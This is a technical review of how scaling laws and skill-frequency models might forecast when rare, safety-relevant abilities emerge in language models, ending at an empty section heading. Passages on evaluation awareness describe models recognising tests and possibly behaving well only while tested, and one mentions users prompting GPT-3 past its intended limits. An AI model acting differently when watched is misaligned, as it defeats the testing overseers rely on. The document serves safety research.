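# Forecasting When Rare, Safety-Relevant Capabilities Appear from How Often Their Skills Occur in Training Data

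## Background: smooth loss, sudden abilities and rare skills

A large language model is a computer program that has learned to predict text by training on a very large collection of examples. Developers can forecast fairly well how accurate a larger model's predictions will be on average, sometimes before they have built it. They are much worse at forecasting when a model will gain a particular ability, such as adding three-digit numbers or finding a flaw in a piece of software. Some of these abilities matter for safety, so developers would want warning of them. One proposal is to forecast them from the training data. On this view, a model learns a great many separate skills, starting with those that are most often useful, so how often a skill is useful in the data would determine how large a training run must be before the skill appears.

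### Parameters, tokens, compute and loss

A language model handles text as tokens, which are fragments ranging from a single character to a whole common word. Given the tokens so far, it assigns each token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. It computes these probabilities with a network of simple connected units, and its parameters, or weights, are the numbers that set the strength of the connections. The parameters start out random. In training, an algorithm compares each prediction with the actual next token and adjusts the parameters slightly to make that token more probable. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), pre-training, the first stage of training, takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips and uses datasets that now contain trillions of items.

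Compute is the amount of arithmetic that a training run uses, counted in floating-point operations. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) uses a standard approximation of six operations per parameter per training token. Training a model with 25 billion parameters on 600 billion tokens therefore takes about 6 × 25 billion × 600 billion, or 9 × 10²², operations. The largest runs had probably passed 10²⁶ operations by 2025. "Scale" can mean parameters, training tokens or compute, and the number of parameters and the amount of data can each grow while the other stays fixed. A forecast that some skill will appear at "ten times the scale" therefore has no definite meaning unless the forecaster specifies which quantity grows tenfold.

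Loss measures how badly the model predicts. If the model gave probability p to the token that actually came next, its loss on that token is −ln p, in units called nats (a logarithm to base 2 gives bits instead). A certain and correct prediction costs nothing, a probability of one half costs 0.69 nats, and a probability of one in a hundred costs 4.6. Over a text of T tokens the loss is the average

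L = −(1/T) Σ ln p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁),

where xₜ is the token at position t. A model with a loss of 2 nats is about as uncertain, on average, as someone choosing blindly among seven equally likely tokens. The average treats every token alike, so a comma counts for as much as the answer to a sum.

### The predictable part: loss as a power law

As training compute grows, loss falls along a power law, so multiplying the compute by a fixed factor always multiplies the loss by another fixed factor. The equation is L = (C₀/C)^α, where L is the loss, C is the compute, C₀ is a constant and α sets how steeply the loss falls. Researchers call this kind of regularity a scaling law. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) surveys published exponents, and nearly all the studies that fitted a pure power law to compute found an α of about 0.05.

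That is a very shallow slope. Suppose a model has a loss of 3.00 nats. With α at 0.05, ten times the compute brings the loss to 2.67, a hundred times to 2.38 and a thousand times to 2.12. Each tenfold increase removes the same proportion, about 11%, and so a smaller and smaller amount. Halving the loss would take 2²⁰ times the compute, or roughly a million. On a graph with logarithmic axes, however, the whole relation is a straight line, and a straight line is easy to extend. (Text is never fully predictable, so the line cannot go down for ever. Many fits add a constant for the part of the loss that no model could remove, and their exponents are then not comparable with 0.05.)

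A recent example of such an extension comes from Marin, a project that publishes its models along with the intermediate stages of their training. According to the model card for *delphi 3e20 6.7Bparams 7Btokens*, Marin fitted a scaling law to the smaller models in its Delphi series and preregistered a forecast for the largest, the 25-billion-parameter model in the calculation above. The forecast used 300 times less compute than the training run and came within 0.2% of the final loss. Three years earlier, OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) described an accurate prediction of GPT-4's final loss on internal code, based on models that used at most a ten-thousandth of the compute.

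Such accuracy takes careful experiments. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* and a well-known 2022 successor disagreed, and *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) cites work that traces such discrepancies to small-scale experiments. It also cites a survey that found published scaling-law estimates hard to reproduce, and unreliable when built from small models. Teams that train a whole series of models with one careful recipe can get the straight line, and for them the total loss is about as predictable as anything in machine learning.

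### The unpredictable part: abilities that appear abruptly

Addition is the standard example of an ability that appears suddenly. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) reports OpenAI's tests of GPT-3 models of different sizes, which were asked in words to add two random numbers below 1,000. No model with fewer than 6 billion parameters got more than 1% of the sums right. The model with 13 billion parameters got 8%, and the model with 175 billion got 80%. With the training data held fixed, going from 13 billion to 175 billion parameters is a thirteenfold increase in compute, which at an exponent of 0.05 lowers the total loss by about 12%, yet accuracy on the sums rose tenfold. Someone who had studied only the smaller models would have had little reason to expect this increase.

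*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the original report on GPT-3, lists no model between 13 billion and 175 billion parameters, so these tests can't show whether accuracy rose steadily or jumped between those sizes.

Emergence is the usual name for a sharp rise of this kind, from near zero or chance, over a small range of scale or training time. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, a 2022 paper by Jason Wei and colleagues, popularized the term and called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. Researchers disagree about whether the sharpness comes from the model or the scoring. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) recounts that critics have shown some jumps vanish when a smooth measure replaces a count of exactly right answers.

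Some sudden jumps remain even under a smooth measure. In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured the probability that a model gives to the correct next token. They used Pythia, a public family of models with many saved stages of training, and took five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten training runs at each size that differed in their random starting point. In one task, the model had to continue a string that had already appeared once in the prompt. The probability of the correct token stayed very low for much of training and then rose sharply between one saved stage and the next. For most of training, those stages are 1,000 steps apart in a run of 143,000, so "abrupt" here means within about 1,000 steps.

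The same experiment showed that whether a model learns an ability can depend on its random start as well as its size. At 160 and 410 million parameters, all ten runs learned the repetition task, though at widely different times. At smaller sizes, some runs learned it and others, identical except for the random start, never did. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar split in small models trained from hundreds of random starts to add long numbers. Near the critical size, the models fell into two clusters, one that could add numbers longer than any in the training data and one that could not. Measuring loss instead of exact answers still showed two clusters. The share of runs that succeeded rose gradually with size, but a single run at each size, which is all anyone can afford with the largest models, would show a sudden jump. A careful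 forecast would therefore give the probability that a run of a given size has the ability, rather than a single size at which the ability appears.

Ganguli and colleagues explain that the total loss can be smooth even when its parts change suddenly, because any one task is a "tiny slice" of everything a model predicts. A rough calculation supports this. Suppose that a skill helps with one prediction in a million and lowers the loss there by 3 nats, which is a large improvement. A model that acquires the skill overnight lowers its total loss by only 0.000003 nats. Marin's forecast was excellent, but it still missed by 0.2%, which on a loss of 2.5 nats would be 0.005 nats, more than a thousand times the skill's effect. The skill could therefore arrive early, late or never without noticeably affecting the forecast's accuracy. *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues,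 2023) goes further and treats the smooth curve as entirely the average of many small jumps.

### Abilities that matter for safety

A capability is safety-relevant if its presence would change the precautions a model needs, such as who may use it, what its developer must test, and how well the developer must guard its weights against theft. Bengio and colleagues discuss several such capabilities. AI systems can find vulnerabilities in software and write malicious code. They can also supply information about making biological and chemical weapons, and in 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would give novices meaningful help with making such weapons. Models also distinguish tests from real use more often than they used to, and a model that can do so may behave well only during tests.

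Ganguli and colleagues warned in 2022 that harmful abilities, like arithmetic before them, might be absent from small models and hard to anticipate in large ones. Developers test each model after training it, but by then they have spent the money, and tests can miss abilities, especially if the model can recognise that it is being tested. A mistake may also be permanent, because a developer cannot recall a model's weights after publishing them. A forecast from the training data would come earlier and would not depend on how the model behaves during testing.

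Many of these abilities probably leave few traces in training text. Most of what people write is news, conversation, fiction, advertising and ordinary code, and knowing how to turn an obscure memory error into a working attack helps predict very little of it. People who have such knowledge often have a motive to keep it secret. Developers also filter their data, partly to remove dangerous material. Recognising a test draws on text about testing language models, and little of that was written before such models existed.

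Even a rare skill can occur many times in a large dataset. If a skill helps with one prediction in ten million, a dataset of ten trillion tokens contains a million occasions to learn it. Some dangerous capabilities also rely mostly on common skills. For example, an attack on a computer system consists largely of ordinary programming, which is abundant on the web, and only some of the steps may require unusual skills.

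### Two meanings of "rare"

"Rare" has two meanings that are easy to confuse in discussions of dangerous AI behaviour. A skill is rare in the training data if it improves few of the predictions a model makes during training. A behaviour is rare in a finished model if the model can produce it but does so only once in many thousands of conversations, or only in response to an unusual prompt.

A skill can be rare in the training data without being rare in a model's output, and vice versa. Swearing is common on the internet and any model trained on web text can do it, yet an assistant trained to be polite seldom swears. Few web pages are in Faroese, but a model that has learned the language may use it whenever a user asks. Ganguli and colleagues describe a case in which behaviour went unnoticed until users found the right inputs. The makers of the video game AI Dungeon had adapted GPT-3 for fantasy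 role-play, and players discovered that suitable prompts could get it to talk about anything. The model already had these abilities before the players found them. Estimating how often a finished model will do something unwanted over millions of uses is a separate problem with its own methods. Skill-frequency models deal with rarity in the training data, and they might forecast when a model acquires a skill rather than when it displays one.

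There is some direct evidence that a larger model can make up for a skill being rarer in the training data, and vice versa. Zhao and colleagues took Qwen2.5-0.5B, a model with half a billion parameters, randomly reset its final layers in 80 different ways, and trained each version further on a mixture of news text and questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. When MMLU questions made up 5% of the mixture, most versions could not even answer in the required format. At 10% they split into a group that failed and a group that did at least as well as guessing, and above 20% all 80 reached about that level. Keeping the share at 10% but using a model three times as large also removed the failures. However, these shares are thousands of times higher than anything likely for a dangerous skill, the models had already been pre-trained, and they mainly had to relearn how to answer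 a multiple-choice question. A forecast would need the same trade-off to hold for skills that help with one prediction in a million or fewer, and to be regular enough that someone who knew a skill's frequency could say, before training began, how many parameters and tokens a model would need to acquire it.

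## How skill-frequency models turn a frequency into a scale

Skill-frequency models supply a rule of this kind. They differ in what a network needs in order to learn something. In the simplest model, one example is enough.

### Hutter's model: one example per feature

Hutter (2021), in *Learning Curve Theory*, analysed a learner that does nothing but memorise. Each training example shows the learner one feature, such as a word, together with the correct label for it, and the learner stores the pair. When the feature comes up again, the learner recalls the label and gets it right. When a feature is new, it gets the label wrong. If feature i turns up in each example with probability pᵢ, the chance that D examples all miss it is (1 − pᵢ)^D. The expected error on the next example is therefore

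E(D) = Σ pᵢ (1 − pᵢ)^D,

which is simply the chance of meeting a feature for the first time.

If a rare feature occurs in a fraction p of training examples, the chance that the learner has met it after D examples is about 1 − e^(−pD). This formula already turns a frequency into a scale, measured in training examples. For a feature that occurs once in a million examples, the chance is 63% after one million examples and 95% after three million. A feature 100 times rarer reaches the same chances after 100 million and 300 million.

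How the total error falls depends on the whole distribution of frequencies. With a limited number of equally common features, it falls exponentially, much faster than in language models. Hutter obtained a realistic curve by assuming a power law, in which the frequency of the i-th most common feature is proportional to i^−(α+1) for some positive α. The error then falls as D^−β, with β = α/(α+1). At any stage, most of the remaining error comes from features with a frequency near 1/D, which the learner is about to encounter. Word frequencies in ordinary text roughly follow such a law. Hutter tried the formula on the first 20,469 words of a book and got a reasonable but imperfect fit, because many of the rarest words had the same count.

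Hutter called the model "totally unrealistic as a Deep Learning model" and left out network size and compute. He also did not know whether the relation between α and β would hold elsewhere.

### The Quantization Model

Michaud and colleagues kept the power law, replaced memorised features with skills, and added rules for parameters and training steps. Their Quantization Model rests on three hypotheses. First, predicting text breaks down into many discrete skills and pieces of knowledge, called quanta. A network either has a quantum or lacks it, and its loss depends only on which quanta it has. Second, some quanta lower the loss more than others, and a well-trained network acquires them in order of usefulness, so scaling up only adds the next quanta in that order. Third, the frequencies with which predictions use the quanta follow a power law.

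Number the quanta from the most used to the least used. The use frequency of quantum k, meaning the share of predictions that benefit from it, is then

pₖ = k^−(α+1) / ζ(α+1),

where ζ(α+1), a value of the Riemann zeta function, makes the shares add up to 1. Suppose that every prediction uses exactly one quantum, and that the loss on it is b while the network lacks the quantum and a afterwards. A network with the first n quanta has the loss

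L = a + (b − a) Σ pₖ,

where the sum runs over the quanta that it still lacks, from n + 1 onwards. An integral approximates this sum as n^−α / (α ζ(α+1)), so the loss above its floor a is proportional to n^−α. The curve is a smooth power law even though each quantum arrives all at once. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical treatment of deep learning, reduces the model to the sum alone: the loss is the total frequency of the missing skills. The quanta need not all be worth the same, either. Michaud and colleagues also worked out a version in which lacking a rarer quantum costs more per use, and they got the same power law with a logarithmic correction.

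The slope of the loss curve gives an estimate of α for language models. Michaud and colleagues measured how loss fell with parameters in the Pythia family and found an exponent of 0.083 over the six smallest models. They left out the seventh and largest because it did not fit the trend. Such a small α implies a very long tail of rare skills. If the power law held exactly, a quantum that helps with one prediction in a million would be about number 33,000 on the list. A network that had learned every quantum up to that point would still lack the one it needed for about 40% of its predictions.

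To connect the number of quanta to scale, the model needs a rule for each resource that can run short.

If every quantum takes up the same number of parameters, c, a network with N parameters has room for n ≈ N/c quanta, and the loss above its floor falls as N^−α.

The amount of training data limits which quanta a network can learn. Suppose a network needs τ examples that use a quantum before it can learn it. A training set of D examples contains about D·pₖ that use quantum k, so the network learns that quantum if D is at least τ/pₖ. This is Hutter's model with a threshold of τ examples instead of one, which makes the outcome depend less on chance. The number of quanta learned then grows as D^(1/(α+1)), and the loss above its floor falls as D^−(α/(α+1)).

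The number of training steps matters because a run may end before the network has finished learning. A rarely used quantum has little influence on each parameter update. If that influence is proportional to pₖ, the network needs a number of steps S proportional to 1/pₖ to learn quantum k, and the exponents are the same as for data.

To predict how much data or how many training steps a model needs to learn a skill, a forecaster needs only the skill's frequency. To predict how many parameters the model needs, the forecaster also needs the skill's frequency rank, because the network must have room for every more common skill. The rank can be calculated from the frequency only if the power law holds.

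### A test on 500 small tasks

Michaud and colleagues tested these rules on artificial data called multitask sparse parity. Each input is a string of 600 bits. The first 500 indicate which of 500 subtasks the network must solve, and the other 100 are random. Each subtask has its own fixed set of three positions among the 100, and the right answer depends on whether the number of ones at those positions is odd or even. A network that looks at only two of the three positions can do no better than guess, so it can hardly learn a subtask in part. The subtasks' frequencies followed a power law with α = 0.4. The most common subtask was therefore about 6,000 times as frequent as the rarest, which came up about once in 17,000 examples.

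The researchers trained networks with a single hidden layer of 10 to 500 units, and in separate runs varied the training set from 10,000 to 5 million examples. The loss on each subtask stayed level and then dropped. The networks learned the subtasks roughly in order of frequency, failing at each one below an approximate threshold of examples or parameters and succeeding above it. The average loss over all 500 subtasks followed a smooth power law. The results were noisier for parameters than for data, possibly because a small network's random initialization affects which subtasks it learns.

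The predicted exponents were less accurate. The number of steps needed to learn a subtask grew as p^−0.81 instead of p^−1, so a subtask 100 times rarer took about 42 times as many steps, not 100. The loss fell with steps as S^−0.45, but the theory predicted S^−0.29. Faster learning of the rare subtasks explains only part of this gap, since it would change the prediction to about S^−0.35. When α was small, the loss also fell faster with data than predicted. Michaud and colleagues thought this might be because they ended each run when the average loss was lowest, before the network had learned all the subtasks it could. When they counted subtasks learned after that point, the number grew with data roughly as predicted.

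The experiment shows that a network can learn tasks in order of frequency if they are indivisible, unrelated and equally hard. Michaud and colleagues built these properties into the data, so the experiment can't show whether the skills in text have them.

### A model that can be solved exactly

Michaud and colleagues had assumed that learning time is inversely proportional to frequency. Nam, Fonseca and colleagues (2024), in *An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws*, derived this from the equations of training, using a much simplified network. Its output is

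f(x) = Σ aₖ bₖ gₖ(x),

where gₖ is a ready-made function that solves subtask k, and aₖ and bₖ are two adjustable numbers that stand for two layers of a network. The network has fully learned skill k when the product aₖbₖ reaches its target value. Each input involves only one subtask, so the skills don't interfere with one another and each has its own equation. Let rₖ be the strength of skill k, as a fraction of the target. Training by gradient descent, in which each step moves the parameters in the direction that lowers the loss fastest, gives

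rₖ(t) = 1 / (1 + (1/r₀ − 1) e^(−λ pₖ t)),

where t is training time, r₀ is the strength at the start, and λ combines the learning rate with the size of the target.

This is a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that stays near zero, rises and then levels off. Nam, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, attribute the delay to the multiplication of two layers. aₖ changes at a rate proportional to bₖ, and bₖ changes at a rate proportional to aₖ, so both change slowly while they are small, and each speeds up the other as it grows. With only one adjustable number per skill, there would be no delay, because the network would start learning every skill immediately and would just learn the rare ones more slowly.

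Frequency enters the equation only through the product pₖt, so a skill that is 100 times rarer follows the same curve, but the wait before the rise and the rise itself each take 100 times as long.

The solvable model gives the same exponents for parameters, data and time as the Quantization Model, and adds one for compute. Nam and colleagues defined compute, C, as the number of parameters, N, multiplied by training time. For a fixed amount of compute, it is best to train just long enough to learn the last skill the network has room for. A shorter run leaves some of that room unused, and a longer one wastes compute because the network can't learn any more skills. Training time must then grow as N^(α+1), and the loss falls as C^(−α/(α+2)), which is about C^(−0.04) when α is 0.083.

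### Calibrating on one skill and predicting five

A real network has to learn the functions gₖ, so Nam and colleagues added one correction for each resource, which they fitted to the behavior of a two-layer network trained on a single subtask. For time, they slowed learning by a factor of 22 (B² = 1/22). For data, they set the number of examples needed to learn a skill at D_c = 800. For parameters, they set the number of hidden units per skill at N_c = 4.

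Nam and colleagues then kept these values and trained networks on five subtasks together, with α = 0.6. The subtasks' frequencies ranged from 59% to 4.5%. Under the data rule, a network should need a training set of about 1,350 examples to master the most common subtask (800 divided by 0.59) and about 17,700 to master the rarest. The calibrated model predicted fairly well when each skill would appear, whether the limit was training time, data or the number of hidden units. They also trained a small transformer, the type of network used in most language models, and the time at which each skill began to appear was again proportional to 1/p.

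This result is cleaner than the p^−0.81 that Michaud and colleagues found, and the reason for the difference is unclear. Michaud and colleagues used Adam, a training algorithm that rescales the adjustment to each parameter, and measured how long each subtask took to reach almost zero loss. Nam and colleagues used ordinary gradient descent in their experiments on training time, and for the transformer they measured how long each skill took to reach 5% of full strength. Developers usually train language models with Adam or a variant of it, so 0.81 may be the more relevant figure.

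The fit failed in several places. The network began to learn each skill at about the predicted time but took longer to finish, because several hidden units learn the same skill, some of them slowly. With far fewer than 800 examples of a skill, the calibrated model predicts partial learning, whereas the network's skill rose more abruptly. Nam and colleagues suspect that a network treats a few examples of a rare skill as noise in its data on common skills. If so, very rare skills would need more examples than the rule predicts.

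Predictions based on the number of hidden units were the least reliable. If each skill needs four units, a network with ten should learn the two most common skills fully and the third by half. In eight of ten runs, the network learned the first two almost fully and the third to between 52% and 92%. In another, it skipped the third skill and learned most of the fourth, which is rarer. In the last, it failed to learn the second skill but learned the third. When a network has room for only a few skills, chance can change the order it learns them in.

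The range of frequencies was also small. The rarest of the five skills was only 13 times rarer than the most common.

### Evidence from real language models

Neither of these experiments used text. For language models, the main tests of the scaling rules use the total loss. Pythia's loss at different model sizes suggests that α is 0.083, in which case the loss should fall with training steps at an exponent of about 0.077. Michaud and colleagues measured between 0.037 and 0.06, so Pythia's loss fell more slowly than the theory predicts, while the loss in the parity experiment fell faster. They also compared the exponents for parameters and data in earlier studies, and judged the results too messy to support or contradict the model.

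In *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared scaling laws on models trained repeatedly on the same limited text, and they report a more favourable result. The widely used Chinchilla law, published in 2022, adds a term for parameters to a term for data, so it implies that extra data lowers the loss by the same amount in a small model as in a large one. Skill-frequency models imply that the benefit of extra data should grow with model size, because a small network has no room for the additional skills that the data could teach it.

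Xu and colleagues trained models of five sizes, from 72 million to 1.4 billion parameters, on four amounts of text, from 100 to 400 million distinct tokens, and the benefit of extra text did grow with size. They then tested a law that Michaud derived from the Quantization Model in 2026:

L = E + (A/N + B/D^(1/(1+α)))^α,

where D here counts distinct tokens and E, A and B are constants. When they fitted each law to the three smaller amounts of text and predicted the losses for the largest, this one had a typical error of 0.015, compared with 0.031 for Chinchilla, and it has one fewer constant to fit. Their own modified version, with an additional constant for how sharply the limit on parameters gives way to the limit on data, brought the error down to 0.006.

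This is good evidence that parameters and data interact roughly as skill-frequency models imply. It is much weaker evidence about individual skills, because a rare skill barely changes the total loss. Xu and colleagues mention a separate theory from the same year with the same scaling properties, so the fit may not show that learning discrete skills causes the scaling.

### A worked example: a skill 100 times rarer

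Suppose a forecaster knows the scale at which networks acquire one skill and wants to predict the scale for another that is 100 times rarer. With α = 0.083, the rules give the following increases in scale.

| What limits learning | Loss above its floor falls as | Increase for a skill 100 times rarer |
|---|---|---|
| Training examples, D | D^−(α/(α+1)) | 100 times |
| Training steps, S | S^−(α/(α+1)) | 100 times |
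| Parameters, N | N^−α | about 70 times |
| Compute, C, with steps and parameters growing together | C^−(α/(α+2)) | about 7,000 times |

The number of parameters needed depends on the skill's rank, k. Frequency is proportional to k^−1.083, so a skill 100 times rarer is 100^(1/1.083), or about 70, times further down the list, and the network needs about 70 times as many parameters. Compute is proportional to parameters multiplied by steps, so it increases by a factor of about 70 × 100, or 7,000. If the reference skill appeared in a training run of 10²² operations, the rarer one would appear at about 7 × 10²⁵, less than the largest runs of 2025 used.

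The compute required depends heavily on what limited the network. If the network already had spare capacity, training it for 100 times as many steps at the same size would be enough, and compute would rise only 100 times. A forecast in terms of compute therefore needs an assumption about how developers will divide it between network size and training steps.

Uncertainty about the exponents affects the compute estimate less than errors in the skill's frequency do. If α were 0.2 instead of 0.083, compute would have to increase by a factor of about 4,600. If steps grew as p^−0.81, as in the parity experiment, the factor would be about 2,900. But the compute required grows almost as the square of a skill's rarity, so a threefold error in the frequency changes the estimate by a factor of 8, and a tenfold error changes it by a factor of more than 80.

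### The forecasting argument in five premises

Michaud and colleagues suggested this use of their model, writing that "future capabilities could be forecasted if one could estimate the frequency" with which a skill would improve predictions in the training data. They did not make such a forecast. For a safety-relevant capability, the argument depends on five premises, which the following sections test.

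1. The capability behaves as one unit. The subtasks in the parity experiments do so by design. Michaud and colleagues said that their riskiest assumption was probably that everything a network learns is discrete. When they followed individual tokens across the Pythia models, most predictions improved at several sizes, not just one, which in their terms means that several quanta contribute. An ability such as breaking into a computer system surely depends on many skills, and a single frequency may not describe it.

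2. Frequency fixes when a network learns the skill. The models treat skills as independent and equally hard. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) criticises the Quantization Model for leaving out how skills depend on and build on one another, and *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) lists rival accounts in which learning one skill sets off the next, or broad training supplies what a narrow skill requires. Difficulty may matter as well. In the layered artificial data of *Learning curves theory for hierarchically compositional data with power-law distributed features* (2025), the number of examples a network needs grows exponentially with the number of layers of rules behind the answer.

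3. Someone can estimate the frequency beforehand. In the parity experiments the researchers chose the frequencies, but nobody has a list of the quanta of English text. Michaud and colleagues looked for them by grouping predictions that affect a trained network's parameters in similar ways. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* objects that such a search has to wait until after training, and that the groups often match no skill that a person would recognise.

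4. The relation found on common skills holds for rare ones. The rarest subtask in the parity experiments came up once in about 17,000 examples. A dangerous skill might help with one prediction in ten million, which is hundreds of times rarer, and any small error in the exponent grows over that distance.

5. Future training data keep the same frequencies. All these models assume a fixed distribution, but developers change their data from one model to the next. If a developer removed half of the text that exercises a skill, the network would need twice as much data to learn it, and nearly four times the compute if parameters and steps grew together. If the developer added text that exercises the skill, it would appear sooner than the forecast.

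## What the frequency of a skill is and how it can be estimated

To estimate how often a skill occurs in ordinary text, a forecaster must first decide what counts as an occurrence. Different definitions give very different counts, and the easiest definition to apply is not the one that skill-frequency models require.

### Mentions, demonstrations and uses

A mention is any passage that refers to a topic, while a demonstration is a passage that shows a skill being used. For example, a biography of a chess champion might mention chess on every page without demonstrating how to play it, while a list of moves demonstrates play even if the word "chess" never appears.

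In the Quantization Model, pₖ is a skill's use frequency, the share of training predictions on which having the skill lowers the loss. This differs from both of the counts above. Measuring it exactly would require running two networks that differ only in this skill over the training text and counting the tokens that the skilled network predicts better. Nobody has such a pair of language models. The count would also depend on the networks' other skills, because a skill lowers the loss little on a token that a network can already predict in another way. Someone would also have to decide how large an improvement must be to count.

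Even an exact use frequency would not fix when a network learns the skill, because some skills need more practice than others. The effective frequency corrects for this, and *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* contains a derivation that gives it a formula. Let p be the share of training examples that need the skill. To learn it, the network's parameters must move a distance d in a certain direction. Each example that needs the skill pushes them that way with average strength s, and the other examples make no consistent contribution. A training step with learning rate η then moves the parameters by about ηps, so the number of steps needed is

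T ≈ d / (ηps).

The ratio d/s is the skill's conditional complexity, κ. Learning time is therefore proportional to κ/p, and p/κ can serve as the effective frequency. If a skill is 10 times as common as another but 20 times as complex, its effective frequency is half as high, so a network takes twice as long to learn it.

In a test on 64 parity tasks of matched complexity, more frequent tasks tended to be learned first, with a rank correlation of −0.80 between frequency and learning time. (A value of −1 would mean that frequency alone determined the order.) Differences in complexity can only weaken this relationship further. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* hints at how much they matter in real models by tracking 91 simple tasks, such as making a word plural or naming a country's capital, in models from four families. The models reached a fixed accuracy on the tasks in a similar order,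 with an average rank correlation of 0.81 between pairs of models, although one had trained mainly on natural language and another on a mixture with much more code. Either these simple skills have similar relative frequencies in very different collections of text, or their difficulty determines much of the order.

Nobody can determine d or s by examining a text. To find κ, researchers have to train a network until it learns the skill, which is the event the forecast is supposed to predict. The complexity is also "conditional" because it depends on what the network has already learned, so it can change during training. If all skills of one kind had roughly the same κ, a forecaster could measure it on common skills of that kind and apply it to rare ones. This assumption seems reasonable for facts that share a form, but much less so for skills like finding software flaws.

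### Three cases

The star Arcturus lies in the constellation Boötes. Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025) report in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* that "Boötes" occurs 2,817 times in the Pile, Pythia's training data. Passages that name both a star and its constellation are much rarer. For the stars in their study, the two names appeared together about 21 times on average in Dolma, a collection of roughly two trillion tokens.

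The use frequency is different again. Knowing the fact helps a network predict "Boötes" after "Arcturus is the brightest star in", unless "Boötes" appeared earlier in the passage and the network can copy it. If a sentence names the constellation first, the network has to predict "Arcturus" instead, and whether that takes the same skill or a second one depends on how skills are defined. Still, these ambiguities probably change the count by a small factor, and the names to look for are easy to list.

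Examples of finding a software vulnerability are harder to count, though text about cybersecurity in general is plentiful. *RedSage* (Suryanto, Naseer and colleagues, 2026) used a classifier to pick cybersecurity text out of FineWeb, a cleaned collection of about 15 trillion tokens from the web, and found 89.8 billion tokens, or 0.6% of the total. *Primus* (Yu, Chiang and colleagues, 2025) applied a different classifier to FineWeb and found 15.3 billion tokens with a lenient cutoff and 1.21 billion with a strict one. Removing near-duplicates reduced these counts to 2.57 billion and 0.23 billion. All five counts are meant to measure the amount of text on the same topic, but the largest is 390 times the smallest.

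Demonstrations are far scarcer. Suryanto and colleagues also collected material on offensive skills from selected public sources, including write-ups by security testers explaining how they broke into a system. This material came to 37.8 million tokens, less than a two-thousandth of the cybersecurity text that their classifier found, though the web surely contains more such material. Yu and colleagues' own collection includes 559,054 descriptions of vulnerabilities, but they average 175 tokens each, which is enough to state what a flaw is but probably not to show how anyone found it.

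Neither count gives the use frequency. Most words in an account of an attack are ordinary English or routine commands, which a network without the skill predicts just as well. But understanding how flaws arise might help a network predict text that no security filter would select, such as a programmer's correction to a line that checks the length of an input. Finding a vulnerability is also a composite skill, so there may be no single frequency to estimate.

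It is unclear what counts as the skill of recognising that one is being tested. A broad count of mentions would include all text about AI. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, removed such text with a blocklist that flagged 9.3% of their pretraining data. But the blocklist also covered fictional machines such as HAL 9000, and very little writing about AI concerns how to tell a test from real use. Demonstrations would be passages in which a speaker works out that a situation is a test, and these might come from spy novels as easily as from AI research. Uses could include recognising an exam paper, which helps a network predict that four lettered options will follow a question. The skill is common if this counts, but if the model must conclude that it is itself being tested, the skill may hardly ever lower the loss on text that people wrote.

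Experiments on existing models do not settle which definition to use. In each of the six models they studied, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, found a direction in the model's internal activity that separates test questions from ordinary user requests. The separation could partly reflect style, since benchmark questions look different from casual requests. In the Olmo 3 family, whose developers also publish earlier training stages, the direction was already present after pre-training and became clearer after the models trained on example conversations. Counting only the pre-training text would therefore miss part of what teaches the skill. At least 93.9% of each model's responses showed no sign of the distinction in their wording, and the internal signal hardly predicted which ones did. A model can thus have the skill in one sense and appear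 to lack it in another, and each sense would need its own frequency.

### Searching the corpus

The most direct method is to search the training text. Merullo and colleagues began with about 10,000 names from 25 kinds of factual relation, such as countries and their capitals. They reconstructed the batches of text that the OLMo models, an earlier generation of Olmo, had received in training, and counted a co-occurrence whenever two related names appeared in the same sequence. Searching about two trillion tokens took 900 processors roughly a day, which is a negligible amount of computation for a developer with access to its own data.

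The results depend on which names the search counts. Merullo and colleagues compared the counts with a measure of how simply and consistently a model represents each relation. The correlation was 0.82 for co-occurrences of the two names, 0.66 for mentions of the first name alone and 0.59 for mentions of the second.

Counting co-occurrences still misses much of what a model learns from. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Under the Influence* by deleting text. They trained a model with the GPT-2 architecture on 4.8 billion tokens of Wikipedia and checked 3,221 facts whose two names co-occurred at least ten times. The model got about 660 of them right. For each of these, they removed every sentence that named both entities, along with sentences that named just one of them if that entity was fairly rare, and trained a second model on the remaining text. The second model got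 261 of these facts wrong, or about 40%, and the rest right. It also got about 160 facts right that the first model had missed, so overall accuracy fell by only 3.2 percentage points. Some of these gains came from deletions that weakened competing answers. For example, with "Warsaw" gone, the model could give "Prague" as the capital of the Czech Republic.

The deletions may have missed sentences that use unusual names, and the researchers trained only one model of each kind. Even so, the result suggests that a network can often pick the right answer from indirect evidence, which a search for direct statements does not count.

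Skills are harder to search for than facts because they have no names. The *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-Base-8B Technical Report* (2025) describes a search for cybersecurity documents using about 800 keywords, which worked much less well than a small classifier trained on 26,000 labelled examples. The *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-8B-Instruct Technical Report* (2025) describes a later count with 795 keywords, in which a handful of terms caused many false matches because they also have meanings outside cybersecurity. A classifier deals with ambiguous words, but it still recognises a topic rather than a skill, and someone has to choose its cutoff.

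The forecaster must also decide whether to count copies. Yu and colleagues compared training a model on 0.23 billion tokens of deduplicated cybersecurity text with training it on an equally large sample that still contained near-duplicates. The deduplicated text produced clearly better scores on cybersecurity questions. A model therefore seems to learn less from a second copy of a page than from a new page, so a raw count overstates the frequency of anything that websites copy from one another.

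### Tracing which documents influence an answer

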